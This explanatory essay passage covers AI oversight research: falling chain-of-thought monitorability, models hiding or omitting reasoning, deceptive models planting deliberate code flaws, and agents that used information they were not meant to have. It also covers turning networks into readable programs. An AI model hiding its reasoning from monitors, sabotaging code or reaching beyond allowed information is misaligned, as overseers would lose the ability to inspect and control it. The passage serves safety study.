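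Written reasoning, which ARC Prize also counts as a program, can leave even more to the network. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved an ARC puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The shorter text would be about 70 words and the longer one about as long as a novel. If 70 words are enough, much of the reasoning probably happens inside the network and is never written down.

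Newer models can do more of this unwritten work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and in December 2026 it found that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

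Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this ability as low in all the leading models. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content they were told to omit, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

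OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better initial training, and some changes to network design, to stronger reasoning without written steps. This trend strengthens the case for programs that run without a network, because a model's hidden reasoning cannot affect such a program once it is finished. There is less reason to rely on reading the code of an agent that stays in charge, since a more capable agent can plan more of its actions without writing any code.

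### Deliberate flaws

A deceptive language model might put a deliberate flaw in clean-looking code, as human programmers have done. Such a flaw may look exactly like an honest mistake, so to rule out deliberate flaws, reviewers have to find every serious mistake. Ordinary code review falls far short of that standard. Faithfulness does not help, because the flaw is already in the text but is hard to notice.

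One reply is to restrict the language. If a language has operations for coloured grids but none for files or the internet, no program written in it can delete a file or send data over the internet. A person can know this without reading the program, provided the software that runs it works correctly. But a restricted language does not prevent bad decisions within its subject. For example, a language limited to addition and multiplication can still express a formula that scores job applicants unfairly.

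Strict coding standards are a looser form of restriction. For example, the rules for C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require a fixed upper limit on nearly every loop and forbid functions that call themselves. No tool can determine for every possible program whether it will finish, but under these rules a tool can check each loop. The rules also make code more uniform, which makes anything odd easier to notice. However, they would have ruled out many of DreamCoder's first list programs, which were functions that call themselves.

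Reading an agent's code may also miss problems that lie outside that code. Rodionov audited the records of earlier game-playing experiments and found that agents had sometimes used information they were not meant to have. Simpler agents, with fewer constraints on their behaviour, were more likely to do so. Rodionov found only one clear case in which an agent seemed to have obtained useful material this way, but discarded all the results from the old setup. Someone who read only an agent's model of a game would probably not have noticed the problem.

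In response, Rodionov isolated the agents more strictly and did not see the behaviour again in the reported runs, but acknowledges that this does not prove the setup secure against a sufficiently capable agent. One advantage of isolation is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the code. It is easiest for a finished program, which may need only its input. An agent run by a commercial language model is harder to isolate because it needs at least a connection to that model and the ability to act in its environment.

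### Turning a trained network into code

People would need these precautions less if they could read the network itself, and some researchers have tried to translate trained networks into programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) introduced an automatic method for this called MIPS. Max Tegmark, a coauthor, has a plan for provably safe AI that depends on this kind of translation.

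MIPS works with recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It takes these steps:

1. It looks for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same results.
3. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states that would let it replace them with whole numbers or binary digits. If a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
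4. It searches for short formulas that describe how these numbers change, and puts them into a Python program.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, as many as two binary digits have combinations. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching the clusters to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and kept the one that gave the shortest program. In outline, that program is:

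```
a = 0, b = 0
for each pair of digits c and d, starting from the right:
    new a = 1 if b + c + d is odd, otherwise 0
    new b = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, otherwise 0
    write down new a
```

This is the method children learn at school, and b is the digit they carry. To add 3 and 1 (011 and 001), the program writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1, which gives 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof-checking tool to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

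The simplification step can make a program much easier to read. For a network that sums the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step had starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, while the simplified program stored the five numbers and added them.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. The tasks were simple, and 13 of the 32 successful programs only return a recent item in the list or add up the last few. The largest network in the benchmark had a hidden state of 81 numbers, and 16 tasks needed only one number. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into clusters, or when the network used continuous quantities, as it did to find the most common number. The number of possible matches between clusters and combinations of binary digits also grows extremely fast. Four binary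 digits have 16 combinations, and there are about 20 trillion ways to match them to clusters.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, turned to transformers, the type of network behind language models. They translated each network into a program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. The translation is nearly exact for suitable networks, but the program can be enormous, so they then removed every part that had little effect on the output. For one four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which measure how often each letter occurs and choose the most frequent.

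The method succeeded on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks and nine of 17 tasks about the grammar of artificial languages. It translated only networks that still worked on inputs longer than those in their training, probably because networks that failed on longer inputs had learned a collection of shortcuts that no short program could reproduce. This limits the method's use for safety, since people most need to inspect networks that behave unreliably.

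Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90% of inputs. People can read exactly what runs if they replace the network with the extracted program. If they keep the network and use the program to explain it, the explanation may be wrong for up to one input in ten.

Work on full language models has translated only parts of them. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the words around it. They gave a language model examples of a head's behaviour on sample sentences and had it write a Python function that imitates that behaviour. The largest model they studied, Llama-3B, has about three billion weights and 672 heads. Across three models, replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised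 perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16%.

The programs cover less of the model than it may seem, because they calculate only which words an attention head attends to, while the network still determines what information the head passes on. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first word and do little. In one of the models, deleting such heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs, until about a quarter were gone. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their programs imitate a substantial share of heads poorly, and that they have not fully described the heads of any model.

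Networks are much easier to translate into programs if someone designs them for it. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a special transformer whose parts settle into separate, simple operations during training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote a network's weights directly, without training it. OpenAI's Astra produced a network that plays Breakout well, and two AI agents then translated it back into Python from its weights, without running it. Both agents found that the network ignores the bricks. Astra had set only 4% of the weights, whereas ordinary training had set nearly all of those in a comparable network.

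The language models that write programs are themselves trained in the ordinary way. Huang and colleagues think a simple program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because its training data is so varied. They find it plausible that such a model contains small readable programs for particular tasks, but have not yet tested this.
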